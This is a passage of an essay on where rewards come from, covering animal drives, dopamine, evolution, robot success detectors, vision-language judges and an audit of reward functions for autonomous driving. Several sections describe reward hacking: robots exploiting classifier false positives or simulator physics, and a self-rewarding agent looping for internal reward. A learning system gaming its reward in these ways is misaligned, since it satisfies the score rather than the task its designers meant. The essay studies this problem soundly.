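Even this reward is partly a proxy. A drink takes time to reach the blood, but the animal has to learn from it straight away, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the animal estimates K from the taste. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount to the stomach, although both routes satisfied thirst equally well. The same shortcut makes saccharin rewarding, since it tastes like food but contains no calories.

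The theory accounts for overeating by adding a bonus to the reward for very palatable food, which makes the simulated animal settle above its set point. This fits the behaviour, but one could add a similar bonus for any appetite the theory fails to predict, so the bonus deserves the least credit of any part of the theory.

### Goals that people set for themselves

Bodily needs explain only a small part of what people do in a day. In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield ask who designs the reward function for a biological agent. Experimenters and programmers can deliver reward from outside, but natural surroundings supply only sights, sounds and tastes, and the agent has to work out what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people and other animals generate their own reward by tracking how far they are from their goals, on several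 dimensions at once, and trying to close the gaps. On this view, a runner who sets out to run ten kilometres gets a reward from completing the tenth that an eleventh would not provide.

People can also change their goals within seconds. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, point out that someone crossing a busy road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to notice which cars are free. They argue that living agents typically have no ground-truth reward function, because what is good depends on what the agent is trying to do. Adding the current goal to the state, as with the rat's salt level, would let a reward function score progress towards that goal, but it would not explain how the goal was chosen.

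Experimental evidence suggests that adopting a goal can make an arbitrary event rewarding. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2022), Samuel McDougle and colleagues had people learn by trial and error which options to choose. A good choice sometimes earned points and at other times produced an unfamiliar picture that the researchers had designated as the goal. People learned from the pictures too, and brain scans showed reward-like responses to them in circuits that use dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. The scans also suggested that the prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold instructions in mind, contributed to these responses.

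The participants in effect supplied their own reward, since the pictures had no value in themselves. But the researchers had told them what to aim for, and the participants could easily see whether they had got it. Someone who wants to be a better friend has to decide what would count as success and then notice whether it has happened.

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025), Guy Davidson and colleagues studied how people make up goals. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated room and translated the games into short computer programs. Each program computes a score from a record of what the player did. It can check the order of events as well as the final result, so it can score building a tower and then knocking it down as easily as getting a ball into a bin. The researchers also built a system that generated new games. When these were similar in kind to the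 human games, human judges could not tell the two apart.

This is good evidence for the modest reading of the reward hypothesis, that a goal has some scoring rule, since people can evidently invent such rules as well as follow them. However, the researchers asked for games that could be scored, which excludes the goals that would be hardest to write down.

Many human goals come from other people, who are not always there to give approval. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulated an agent in a small grid, where a caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square and each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. When the caregiver left halfway through training, an ordinary agent soon stopped reaching the square, because moving now brought only the penalty. Another agent had trained a network to predict the caregiver's rewards. It used those predictions after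 the caregiver left, and kept reaching the square as before.

An agent that supplies its own reward can hack it. When the network was trained on a twelfth of the data, it was less accurate, and the agent learned to go round in loops that earned a high internal reward without reaching the square.

### One bird and two rewards

All these accounts give the agent one reward at a time. Byrnes, who later criticised Silver and Sutton's plan for artificial tutors, argued in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) that an agent needs more than one at once. In his example, a young songbird has to learn which muscle movements produce a good song and also decide whether to practise or look for food.

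Suppose a bird's songs are scored out of 10 for quality, its present song scores 2, and foraging is worth 5 (the numbers are invented). If the reward for singing equals the song's quality, the bird will go foraging even though it badly needs practice. Suppose instead that the reward for practising is 10 minus the quality. A bad singer now gets 8 and keeps practising, but a song of quality 7 gets only 3, so the part of the brain that controls the muscles learns to sing badly. Rewarding improvement doesn't help either, because a slow learner would get almost nothing and give up.

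Byrnes's solution is to send different reward signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the muscles gets more reward for a better song, and the part that decides how the bird spends its time gets more reward for practising when the song is bad. He reports that songbird brains are organised this way, citing work by the neuroscientists Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg.

A single reward would be enough for a patient bird only if the bird knew that practice leads to better songs. An agent with a discount factor close to 1 would count those later songs, but a bird learning its first song has no experience of practice improving its singing. Its ancestors' survival has to take the place of that experience.

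Byrnes makes a similar argument about perception. If every part of the brain learned to avoid unpleasant surprises, a camper frightened by a spider might learn to avoid the outback, but he might also learn not to recognise spiders. Some parts of the brain therefore need to learn to predict accurately, whether or not the prediction is welcome.

The songbird is a problem for Silver and Sutton's stronger thesis that maximising reward is enough to produce all the abilities of intelligence, at least if the thesis is about learning within one lifetime. It is much less of a problem for the hypothesis that goals can be expressed as rewards. A biologist could still rank the bird's possible lives by number of surviving offspring, and the two signals would be a way of ranking high.

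### Evolution as the source of the reward function

The best-known defence of reward in biology relies on this distinction between what evolution selects for and what the animal learns from. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto start with a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life, and a range of environments the agent might be born into. They then try out different reward functions. For each one, an agent lives in the environments and learns from that reward, and the researchers record its fitness. The best reward function is

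r* = the r that gives the highest average F(h)

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from r. The agent never receives F itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto had a computer search for good reward functions in simulated worlds, and found that the best one need not look much like fitness and can work considerably better than rewarding fitness directly.

An animal can learn what to eat from a sweet taste that arrives within a second, but not from the number of its grandchildren. Natural selection acted on whole lives over many generations, and the survivors inherited brains that evaluate each mouthful. Sutton and Barto count the machinery that computes reward as part of the environment, so a reward computed in the animal's own brain fits their textbook framework unchanged.

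This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody supplies the reward, but it makes the poor-proxy complaint harder to avoid. If reward and fitness differ by design, reward is a proxy for fitness that worked in the ancestors' surroundings. A liking for sugar, for example, is less useful where sugar is easy to get. Byrnes adds that if "reward" means the whole evolutionary process, the claim that it can produce intelligence is trivially true, since evolution has already produced humans.

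Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that biological goals are hard to reduce to a single number. They are responding to Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan's paper on the field's dogmas. They concede that having several drives doesn't rule out a single number, because Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines any number of drives into one distance. Their objection is about the form drives take. Because body temperature has lethal limits, they think an animal treats it as a condition to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise.

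They give the example of an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Suppose the budget is a 5 percent chance of death per day (these numbers are also invented). Foraging all day brings 10 units of food at a 10 percent risk, and hiding brings no food at no risk. Foraging exceeds the budget, so hiding is the better of the two. But an animal that tosses a coin each morning to choose between them gets 5 units on average at a 5 percent risk, which is more food than hiding brings and still within the budget.

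No reward function can produce this order of preference. The expected return from tossing the coin is always halfway between the returns from foraging and hiding, so it cannot be higher than both. A designer might subtract a penalty from the animal's reward for each percentage point of risk. If the penalty is below 1 unit per point, the animal should forage every day, and if it is above 1 unit, the animal should hide every day. At exactly 1 unit it would be indifferent, so no penalty makes the coin strictly the best choice.

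The mathematics is right, but drives probably don't work this way. A lethal temperature limits what actually happens to an animal, and an ordinary reward function can represent that limit with a large penalty for crossing it. The example instead depends on a limit on average risk. We would also expect natural selection to favor animals that trade food against danger at some rate, since an animal facing a 5.1 percent risk is hardly worse off than one facing 4.9 percent. To support their claim, Hamidi and Deacon would need evidence that animals keep to fixed limits on average risk.

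They also argue that evolution has no single scale of success, because there is no fact about whether grass is better than a grasshopper. That seems true, but it concerns comparisons between species. A grasshopper may still have a complete order of preference among the things it can do.

Their point about explanation is stronger. Reward depends on set points, which are usually explained as products of evolution. That doesn't explain how there came to be a self-maintaining organism for evolution to work on. They look for the answer in thermodynamics but do not claim to have a complete one. A defender of reward can accept all of this, because explaining where a reward function came from does not show that it doesn't exist.

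### What dopamine neurons respond to

Bursts of activity in dopamine neurons are widely thought to signal the prediction error, the difference r − V in the learning formula above. They are therefore the closest thing to a reward signal that anyone can record in an animal, and both sides cite them.

Much of the evidence supports the idea that the brain computes reward from the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin cite findings that ghrelin, a hormone that rises with hunger, increases dopamine activity, while leptin and insulin reduce it. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, researchers recorded dopamine neurons in rats tasting salt. In rats with normal salt levels, activity fell below baseline, which resembles a penalty. After salt depletion, the same chemical produced something like a reward signal, with activity rising sharply to peaks even higher than those the researchers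 had seen for sugar.

Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) tested the homeostatic theory against such data in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. They fitted simulated rats to the drinking behavior of real salt-depleted rats, which strongly prefer sodium to potassium. Although fitted only to drinking, the simulated rats also reproduced the pattern of dopamine responses. They liked lithium as much as sodium, as real rats do. Lithium tastes like sodium to a rat but does nothing for the shortage, so this is another case of a reward that measures taste instead of the need.

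The simulation succeeded with only one bodily variable, so it could not show whether a brain combines several needs into one number. The simulated rats also learned the value of each solution by drinking it, so the simulation does not explain why a real rat approaches the salt lever before it has tasted anything. To explain that, the theory needs an agent that predicts the taste and then works out how valuable it would be.

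On the other side, Hamidi and Deacon cite recent studies in which individual dopamine neurons signalled errors about different features of an outcome, and in which several independent pathways carried reward information from the body to the dopamine system. These findings count against the idea that one number is broadcast to the whole brain, and they fit Byrnes's songbird example. They do not show that the animal lacks a single order of preference, because it could still combine the separate signals, as a shop with separate accounts for bread and milk can work out one profit.

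More recordings are unlikely to settle that question, because neurons that carry many signals could belong to an animal with one overall goal or several. The animal's choices would be better evidence. If it reliably preferred a gamble between foraging and hiding to getting either one for certain, and researchers could rule out changes in hunger as the reason, no single reward would explain its preferences.

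## A robot arm in an ordinary room

An animal inherits a way to tell whether a mouthful was worth eating, but the people who train a robot arm have to supply its judgement of success. In a simulator this can take one line of code. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, trained a robot hand on eight simulated tasks, and their test for having grasped and lifted a cup was "Object height z ≥ 0.20 m". The simulator already tracks every object's position, so the program only has to compare the cup's height with 20 centimetres. For screwing in a light bulb, it checks whether the bulb has made more than one full turn.

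In an ordinary room, no sensor reports the height of the cup. The robot has camera images and the angles of its own joints, and the reward function has to work out from these whether the cup is in the air. Language models can now write reward code, but here the code would have no height measurement to use. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their own robot experiments, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) call the scoring of real tasks "a challenging perceptual problem of its own". They add that learning directly from camera images is attractive partly because engineers need not build a separate vision system to locate objects, but that engineers may have to build one anyway if the reward must be calculated from the same images.

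### Training where the number exists

Engineers can avoid the problem by training the robot in simulation and moving the finished policy to the room. Yu and colleagues started with policies trained on 890 human demonstrations on the real robot. These policies succeeded in 37.8 percent of real attempts, averaged over the eight tasks. After further training in simulation with an unrestricted reinforcement learning method, average success reached 61.8 percent in the simulator but fell to 17.8 percent on the real robot. The policy for lifting a cup succeeded in 57.9 percent of simulated attempts and in none of the 15 real ones. In a task of pushing a ball into a small goal, the hand learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which worked only because of the way the simulator modeled contact between objects.

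The reward function was accurate in these cases, since the simulated ball was in the simulated goal. The simulated physics had errors, and the policy learned to exploit them, much as the CoastRunners agent learned to exploit its lagoon. Yu and colleagues got much better results by restricting the policy to actions close to those the original policy could already produce, with real-world success averaging 89.9 percent.

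A robot can learn a skill for use in a room without receiving a reward there. But somebody has to scan each scene, model the objects in it and write the criterion for success. The finished policy has no way to evaluate its own attempts, so if the owner buys heavier cups, the robot cannot learn from dropping them.

### Extra sensors and hand-written rules

Researchers who train robots in the real world have often added sensors to score the robots' attempts. Ibarz and colleagues describe using a motion sensor to measure the angles of a door and its handle in a door-opening experiment, and a motion-capture system to measure a robot's speed in a walking experiment. Other laboratories have tracked poured liquids with thermal cameras. Such readings can be accurate, but each new task needs new equipment, and a household would have to accept sensors on its doors. Laboratories also use extra equipment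 to keep practice going. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, mention a set-up in which a second robot picked up the balls that the first one dropped.

The sensors already inside a robot cost nothing extra, but they mostly measure the robot itself. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried using them to train an arm to drape a cloth over a box. They rewarded the arm for bringing its gripper closer to the right final position. The arm learned to move the gripper there in a straight line, which was the best way to earn that reward but could not drape the cloth over the box.

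Hand-written rules work better when success is easy to detect. In a grasping project that Ibarz and colleagues review, a program labelled each grasp automatically by checking how far the gripper's fingers had closed and comparing camera images with and without the object. Seven robots practised over several months with one human operator, and after about half a million attempts the policy could pick up 86 percent of objects it had never encountered. Another 28,000 grasps raised the figure to 96 percent.

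This rule shows that rewards can be obtained outside games, but its use is limited. It detects that the gripper is holding something, so it would count a grasp of the wrong object as a success, and it can't judge whether a shirt has been folded. Camera-based rules also depend on conditions that nobody thinks to write down. While collecting data around the clock, Ibarz and colleagues found that the ceiling lights had been switching off automatically for part of the night, which produced very dark images and compromised some of the data.

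### A photograph of the goal

A user can also show the robot a picture of the desired result. In one method that Ibarz and colleagues review, the robot first pushes objects around without a goal and trains a network to predict the video that will follow from a sequence of movements. The robot then searches for the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the user's picture, and carries it out. A single trained network can serve many tasks this way, from putting an apple on a plate to folding a pair of shorts, and nobody has to score anything during data collection. But the search tends to favour sequences for which the prediction is too optimistic or the measure of similarity is misleading.

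A photograph also specifies too much. Singh and colleagues had their arm put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. A goal image can show the book in only one slot, so a robot that tried to match it would carry the book there even when another slot was nearer. Their system learned from images of books in different slots, and it usually chose the nearest one. It learned a condition that several arrangements could meet, which is closer to what people mean by putting a book away.

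### How a policy exploits a success detector

A success detector is a program that judges from sensor data whether a task is done. It is usually a classifier, a network trained on images that a person has marked as successes or failures. For each new image it outputs a probability p of success, and the robot can use the logarithm of p as its reward. The reward is about −4.6 when p is 0.01, about −0.7 when p is 0.5, and 0 when p is 1. This reward often rises gradually as the robot gets closer to finishing, which makes learning easier than it is with a reward given only at the end.

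*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Avi Singh, 2019) describes a robot that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Instead, it learned to move its arm in a peculiar way, and the detector reported a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still off the marker.

The classifier learns from a limited set of images, and its output is reliable only for images that resemble them. Early in training, the robot tries many different movements, some of which put the arm in poses that those images did not include. For a few of those poses, the classifier happens to output a high probability. Reinforcement learning makes any action that led to a high score more likely, whether or not the score was accurate, so the robot returns to the strange pose more and more often until it goes there every time.

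Testing the detector before training gives little protection. Suppose it wrongly accepts 20 of 1,000 recorded images, an error rate of 2 percent. If the policy learns to reproduce one of those 20 images, the error rate during training approaches 100 percent.

No one can collect every kind of failure in advance, so Singh and colleagues use the robot's own attempts instead. Their procedure extends an earlier method called variational inverse control with events, and it alternates between two stages. First, they hold the classifier fixed and train the policy to get a higher score. Then they retrain the classifier, using the user's images as examples of success and images from the robot's attempts as examples of failure. A strange pose that the old classifier wrongly scored as a success now appears many times among the failures and never among the successes, so its score drops and the policy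 has to change to score well.

This labels even the robot's real successes as failures, but a simplified calculation shows why it can still work. Suppose the classifier trains on 80 images from the user, all showing the finished task, and 80 from the robot, half of which show it. Of the 120 images of a finished task, 80 are labelled "success" and 40 "failure", so the best estimate of the probability that such an image is labelled "success" is 80/120, or 0.67. Images of an unfinished task are all labelled "failure" and score near 0. If the robot later succeeds every time, a finished task scores 80/160, or 0.5, which is still far more than the robot would get by going back to the strange pose.

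The earlier method could need thousands of success images to work well. Singh and colleagues used 80 per task and supplemented them with answers from the user. At regular intervals, the system showed the user the recent image that the classifier had scored highest and asked whether it showed a success. They also tried asking about the images the classifier was least certain about, a common approach in machine learning, but this worked less well. A policy trained to get high scores exploits false positives, which are found among the highest-scoring images.

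| Task (success in 10 trials) | Fixed detector | Own attempts as failures | Questions to the user | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Ten trials is a small sample, and a policy that works three times in four would still have about a 6 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. But luck is unlikely to explain the fixed detector's complete failure on all three tasks. The combined method needed 90 minutes to 4 hours of practice and only 25 to 75 answers from the user, who therefore judged fewer than one in 200 of the moments the robot went through. A person still decides what counts as success, and the classifier extends those decisions to moments that nobody judged. Since the user answers from the robot's own camera images, both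 the user and the classifier would miss an error that the camera does not show.

### Practice without anyone in the room

In those experiments somebody also had to put the mug back after each attempt, a requirement that Zhu and colleagues removed too. They gave a three-fingered robot hand images of a finished task and left it to practise alone, with a camera as its only sensor. The hand learned to turn a valve to a given angle in 17 hours and to slide beads along an abacus row in 5. Afterwards it succeeded from nearly all the starting positions they tried, coming within 15 degrees of the goal for the valve and 2 centimetres for the beads.

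Combining a learned detector with uninterrupted practice did not work on its own. In simulation, the hand would move the object close to the goal and then stay there, collecting reward. It had little experience of other situations, so it failed when tested from a new starting position. Zhu and colleagues observe that outside resets also give the robot information about which situations it will have to handle. They replaced the resets with a second policy that took over at regular intervals and earned reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This moved the object around, so the first policy had to practise from new positions. A network that compressed the camera images into a few numbers also helped with the harder simulated tasks.

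The robot therefore generated two rewards itself, one for matching the user's images and one for novelty. Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a robot can learn in the physical world without anyone scoring it as it goes. However, turning a valve that is bolted in place is an especially favourable task. Nothing can roll off the table and scattering the beads does no harm, but a robot rewarded for novelty in a kitchen could cause damage.

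### Examples in place of a reward

All of these methods first build something that produces a reward and then maximise it. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021), Benjamin Eysenbach, Sergey Levine and Ruslan Salakhutdinov skip the first stage. The user provides examples of states in which the task is done, and the robot learns directly which actions are likely to lead to similar states. This is called example-based control.

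Let S(s, a) be the probability of finding the task done at some randomly chosen future moment, with earlier moments more likely to be chosen, if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The central idea is that this probability can be written in terms of itself one step later:

S(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(s) + γ · average of S(s′, a′)

Here p(s) is the probability that state s already counts as success, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount rate. Suppose the task is to put a cup on a shelf, the cup stays there once it arrives, and γ is 0.9. With the cup on the shelf, S = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × S, which gives S = 1. One action earlier, S is 0.9, and two actions earlier, it is 0.81. For an action that breaks the cup, S is 0. The robot can choose well by picking the action with the highest S.

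The distribution p(s) is unknown, and the method avoids estimating it. Instead, it trains a classifier to tell the user's examples from the robot's ordinary experience. The examples are labelled "success". The robot's own moves have no labels, so the training procedure computes one for each move from the classifier's current output for the next state. The higher that output, the higher the move's label. Over many rounds, credit spreads backwards from the examples to the moves that lead towards them.

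Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov tested the method on simulated manipulation tasks, where it learned without a reward function. These goals can still be described by one, because the equation above has the same form as the ordinary equation for expected return, with (1 − γ) · p(s) in place of the reward. On the modest reading of the reward hypothesis, then, the goal is still a reward to be maximised. The result bears on the ambitious reading, because the agent learned without receiving a reward or having a separate program compute one. Someone still had to supply the examples, and the method will wrongly give credit to states that merely resemble them.

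### One verdict per attempt

The most impressive recent results use a simpler source of judgement, which is a person who says whether each attempt worked. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trains networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company improves such a network through practice. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward follows from that label:

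- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 for the last step if the attempt succeeded
- −C for the last step if it failed, where C is a large constant

This reward is the −1 per step that Sutton and Barto's maze exercise called for, with a penalty C for failure. The penalty has to be large. If C were 100, an attempt that failed after 10 steps would have a return of −110, while one that succeeded after 500 steps would have −500, so the robot would get a higher return by failing quickly.

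One label for a task that takes several minutes gives little information about which movements were good. The company therefore trains a second network to predict the remaining return from the camera images at any moment. For a successful attempt, this return is minus the number of steps left. Comparing two predictions shows whether the movements between them helped. Suppose the network predicts −400 at one moment and −300 fifty steps later. The robot has come 100 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, so this stretch was 50 better than expected. If the robot had fumbled and the later prediction were −420, the stretch would have been 70 worse than expected. This difference from what was expected is called the advantage.

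The main network then trains on all the recorded movements, good and bad, each with a line of text marking its advantage as positive or negative. When the robot performs a task, it always runs with the positive text, so it produces the kind of movement that went with better progress. When a person takes over to correct a mistake, those movements always count as positive, which assumes that the corrections are good.

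On some of the hardest tasks, such as folding varied laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company ran one robot making espresso for 13 hours and another folding unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. Others have adopted the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies it to a humanoid robot for shops and uses the progress network only during training.

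The progress network is a proxy, so a policy could exploit it as the arm exploited the detector in Avi Singh's example. This is less likely because the policy learns to imitate the better part of what robots and people have already done, rather than searching freely for whatever scores highest. After each round of practice, the network also trains again on the new attempts and the human verdicts on them, so it can learn from attempts that looked promising but failed. However, somebody has to evaluate every attempt. A company can pay people to do this, but that leaves open what a robot should learn from attempts that nobody evaluates.

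### Vision-language models as judges

If human scoring is expensive, an engineer could instead use a vision-language model, a general-purpose network that answers questions about images and text. The engineer would show it a video of the attempt, give it the instruction and ask how well the robot did. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 videos of 14 types of robot. Each model scored the attempts from 1 for no success to 5 for a perfect result, and people had checked the reference scores.

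The error is the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, answering 3 every time would give an error of 1.2.

| Model | Average error, all videos | Average error, real policy trials |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
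| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last of the 22) | 1.61 | 1.44 |

RoboReward 8B is a small model that Lee and colleagues trained for the purpose. The right-hand column covers robots' own attempts at tasks, including natural failures, which are closer to what a judge would face in practice. All but the last model in the table did worse on it. Accuracy also varied widely between laboratories' videos. GPT-5 had an error of 0.28 on one set and 1.37 on another, so an engineer who tested it in one kitchen would learn little about how accurate it would be in the next. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

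Collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, because people record demonstrations to show how a task is done. Lee and colleagues created failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short. When they trained a smaller version of their model without these artificial failures, its error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. They describe an earlier leaderboard, OpenGVL, that contains only successful demonstrations and so can't measure how often a model would accept a failed attempt.

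They then used the judges to train a real arm on two tasks it had not been trained on, with these success rates in 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The judge that taught the monkey task half the time had an average error a quarter of a point lower than the one that taught almost nothing. With 20 trials, the gap between 50 and 75 percent could partly be chance, but the judges rank in the same order on both tasks. That order also agrees with the simulations, in which more accurate judges produced better policies.

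Even so, average error may be the wrong measure. It treats a score one point too high the same as a score one point too low, whereas training pushes a policy towards the scores that are too high. Lee and colleagues did not retrain their judge on the arm's attempts, so it was a fixed detector of the kind that failed completely in 2019. It did much better, presumably because it had learned from a far wider range of failures. But training lasted only 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt. If most attempts ran to the limit, the arm made fewer than a hundred, which left little time for the policy to encounter the judge's mistakes.

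### If success detection became cheap

Defenders of reward can reasonably say that this objection is about the state of technology. In 2017, scoring a robot's attempts to open a door required a motion sensor on the door. Two years later, 80 photographs and a few dozen answers were enough. By 2026, RoboReward 8B, which had no extra training for the task, could be used to train an arm to open a drawer most of the time. If the trend continues, anyone will be able to get a usable score by describing a task in a sentence, and the lack of a built-in score in ordinary rooms will no longer matter.

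I think the defence is right in principle for tasks whose result a camera can see when the robot finishes, which includes a lot of housework. People also make mistakes when judging success, but their labels in these experiments were good enough to train useful robots. However, the judge has to stay accurate while a policy is optimising against it, and recorded videos cannot test that. A better test would train policies against a judge for a long time and have people inspect the attempts it scored highest, as Singh and colleagues did with their questions. Their results, and Physical Intelligence's, suggest that a judge can stay accurate with a modest amount of human checking if it keeps learning from the robot's attempts.

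The results of other tasks are not visible when the arm finishes. A camera image does not show whether a chicken is cooked through or whether a shelf will hold next month, so a better vision model would not help.

Someone also has to decide what the judge should look for. Physical Intelligence counts an espresso as a success only if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake such as spilling the coffee. In one laundry test, a folded shirt counted only if the collar faced up. People chose these conditions because they knew what tends to go wrong with coffee and shirts. A general detector would apply whatever conditions it was given. If the instruction mentioned only the cup and the shelf, the detector could correctly report a success even if the robot had knocked a plate to the floor on the way.

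## Reward functions that experts wrote for driving and for a test game

If a robot's owner subtracts reward for broken plates, someone has to decide how many cups on the shelf make up for one broken plate. Designers of self-driving cars face the same decision about injuries. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how specialists had made this decision. They collected 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including all those they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose ten for closer study and wrote to the researchers for details missing from the papers.

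Nothing in a car or on a road gives a drive an overall score. Knox and colleagues list eight things we might want such a score to cover: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A reward function has to measure each of these and combine them into one number, although passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators would weigh them differently.

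Nobody has established the right weights, so Knox and colleagues devised eight "sanity checks" to test the published reward functions for faults that people can recognise without knowing the correct answer.

| Check | What it looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Extra reward for behaviour that is supposed to lead to good driving | 13 of 19 |
| Order of preference | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
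| Risk tolerance | More willingness to risk a crash than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Bad habits in the trained car that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the trained car does well | All 8 teams that described their process |
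| Incomplete description | A paper that does not fully state the task and reward | 9 of 10 |

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) report the result for missing attributes in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, the journal version of the audit. That version treats a failure on any of the first five checks as a fault and a failure on the last three as a warning.

The eight teams all started with a weighted sum and changed its weights or terms by hand until the trained car drove well enough. As with the Gran Turismo agent, people decided this by watching the car. The final reward function satisfied them with one learning program, one set of roads and one length of training, and nobody knows how it would do with others. Knox and colleagues do approve of revising a reward function when watching the car teaches its designers something new about what they want. They also suspect that they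 found so few loopholes because designers remove the ones they notice during tuning.

### Rewarding the habits of good drivers

The shaping in the 13 papers rewarded cars for overtaking or for keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or having the turn signal on. Each rule encourages a habit that usually goes with good driving, but there are exceptions. For example, the rule against changing lanes also penalises a car that moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. In the audit's one mild loophole, the reward in a racing game encouraged a car to stay in the middle of the track, so it always tried to do that and did not take the best line.

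Such mistakes are hard to notice because shaping often speeds up learning, as it did for the Dota team, and a designer who sees quick progress has no reason to suspect that shaping may also have lowered the best result the agent can reach.

Knox and colleagues recommend forms of shaping that provably leave the best policy unchanged. In the best-known method, the designer gives every position a score for how promising it looks, and the car gains or loses reward as its score rises or falls. Without discounting, these extra rewards add up to the last score minus the first. If every ending, whether arrival or crash, has the same score, they add the same amount to every drive from a given starting point and cannot change which drive is best. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping claimed a guarantee like this, or even said which parts of the reward defined the goal and which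 were hints.

Only three of those eight papers reported the trained car's return. The other five measured its performance in other ways, which makes it hard to tell whether a car crashed because of poor learning or a flawed reward function.

### A crash that earns more than parking

Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They assumed that anyone would prefer staying parked to a certain collision, but seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave the crash a higher return.

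In Jianyu Chen and colleagues' 2019 program for driving through a simulated roundabout, the car could make up for a collision with about a fifth of a second of driving at its best speed. Every tenth of a second, the car's reward was its speed in metres per second, up to a best speed of 5, minus 0.1 to discourage delay. A collision subtracted 10, while driving at the best speed added 4.9 every tenth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimated that the total reward would be 1,225 for completing the trip, 601.5 for crashing halfway, and −50 for staying parked until time ran out.

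The car would not crash on purpose, since it gets about twice as much for arriving. But most of the deterrent to crashing is the reward the car would lose on the rest of the trip, which shrinks as the trip goes on. Collisions therefore matter less near the destination, which nobody would choose deliberately. On the same estimates, a crash at the start would leave the car 1,236 worse off than arriving safely, compared with only 60 for a crash one second before the end.

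### How much risk the numbers accept

Drivers choose between levels of risk, so a reward function also has to get the trade-off between a likely arrival and an unlikely crash right. Suppose a car gets 100 for arriving, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying parked (these numbers are invented). If q is the probability of a crash, the expected return from driving is

100 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 100 − 200q

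This is above 0 whenever q is below 0.5, so although the crash penalty may look severe, the car still does better by driving than by parking at any crash risk below 50 percent. If the designer wanted it to stay parked unless the risk was below one in a million, the penalty would have to be about 100 million.

Knox and colleagues expressed the break-even risk as the distance driven per collision. Assuming each trip in the invented example is one kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, the car breaks even when it completes one trip for every trip that ends in a crash. That is one collision every 1.5 kilometres.

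They did the same for the two reward functions that had ranked parking above a guaranteed crash. One, by David Isele and colleagues, was for turning at a road junction. It gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed that the turn was about 20 metres long and took four seconds. The returns are then 0.8 for getting across, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for waiting until the 20-second limit. Going and waiting have equal expected returns when the car gets across 83 percent of the time, so the car should go even if it would crash on nearly one turn in six. At that rate it would crash about once every 110 metres, even though the penalty for a collision is ten times the reward for getting across.

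The most cautious of the nine was for driving through a crowd, and its collision penalty rose with the square of the car's speed. It broke even at one collision every 1.02 kilometres. (The appendix misprints one of the returns behind this figure, but recalculating it from the reward formula gives the same distance.)

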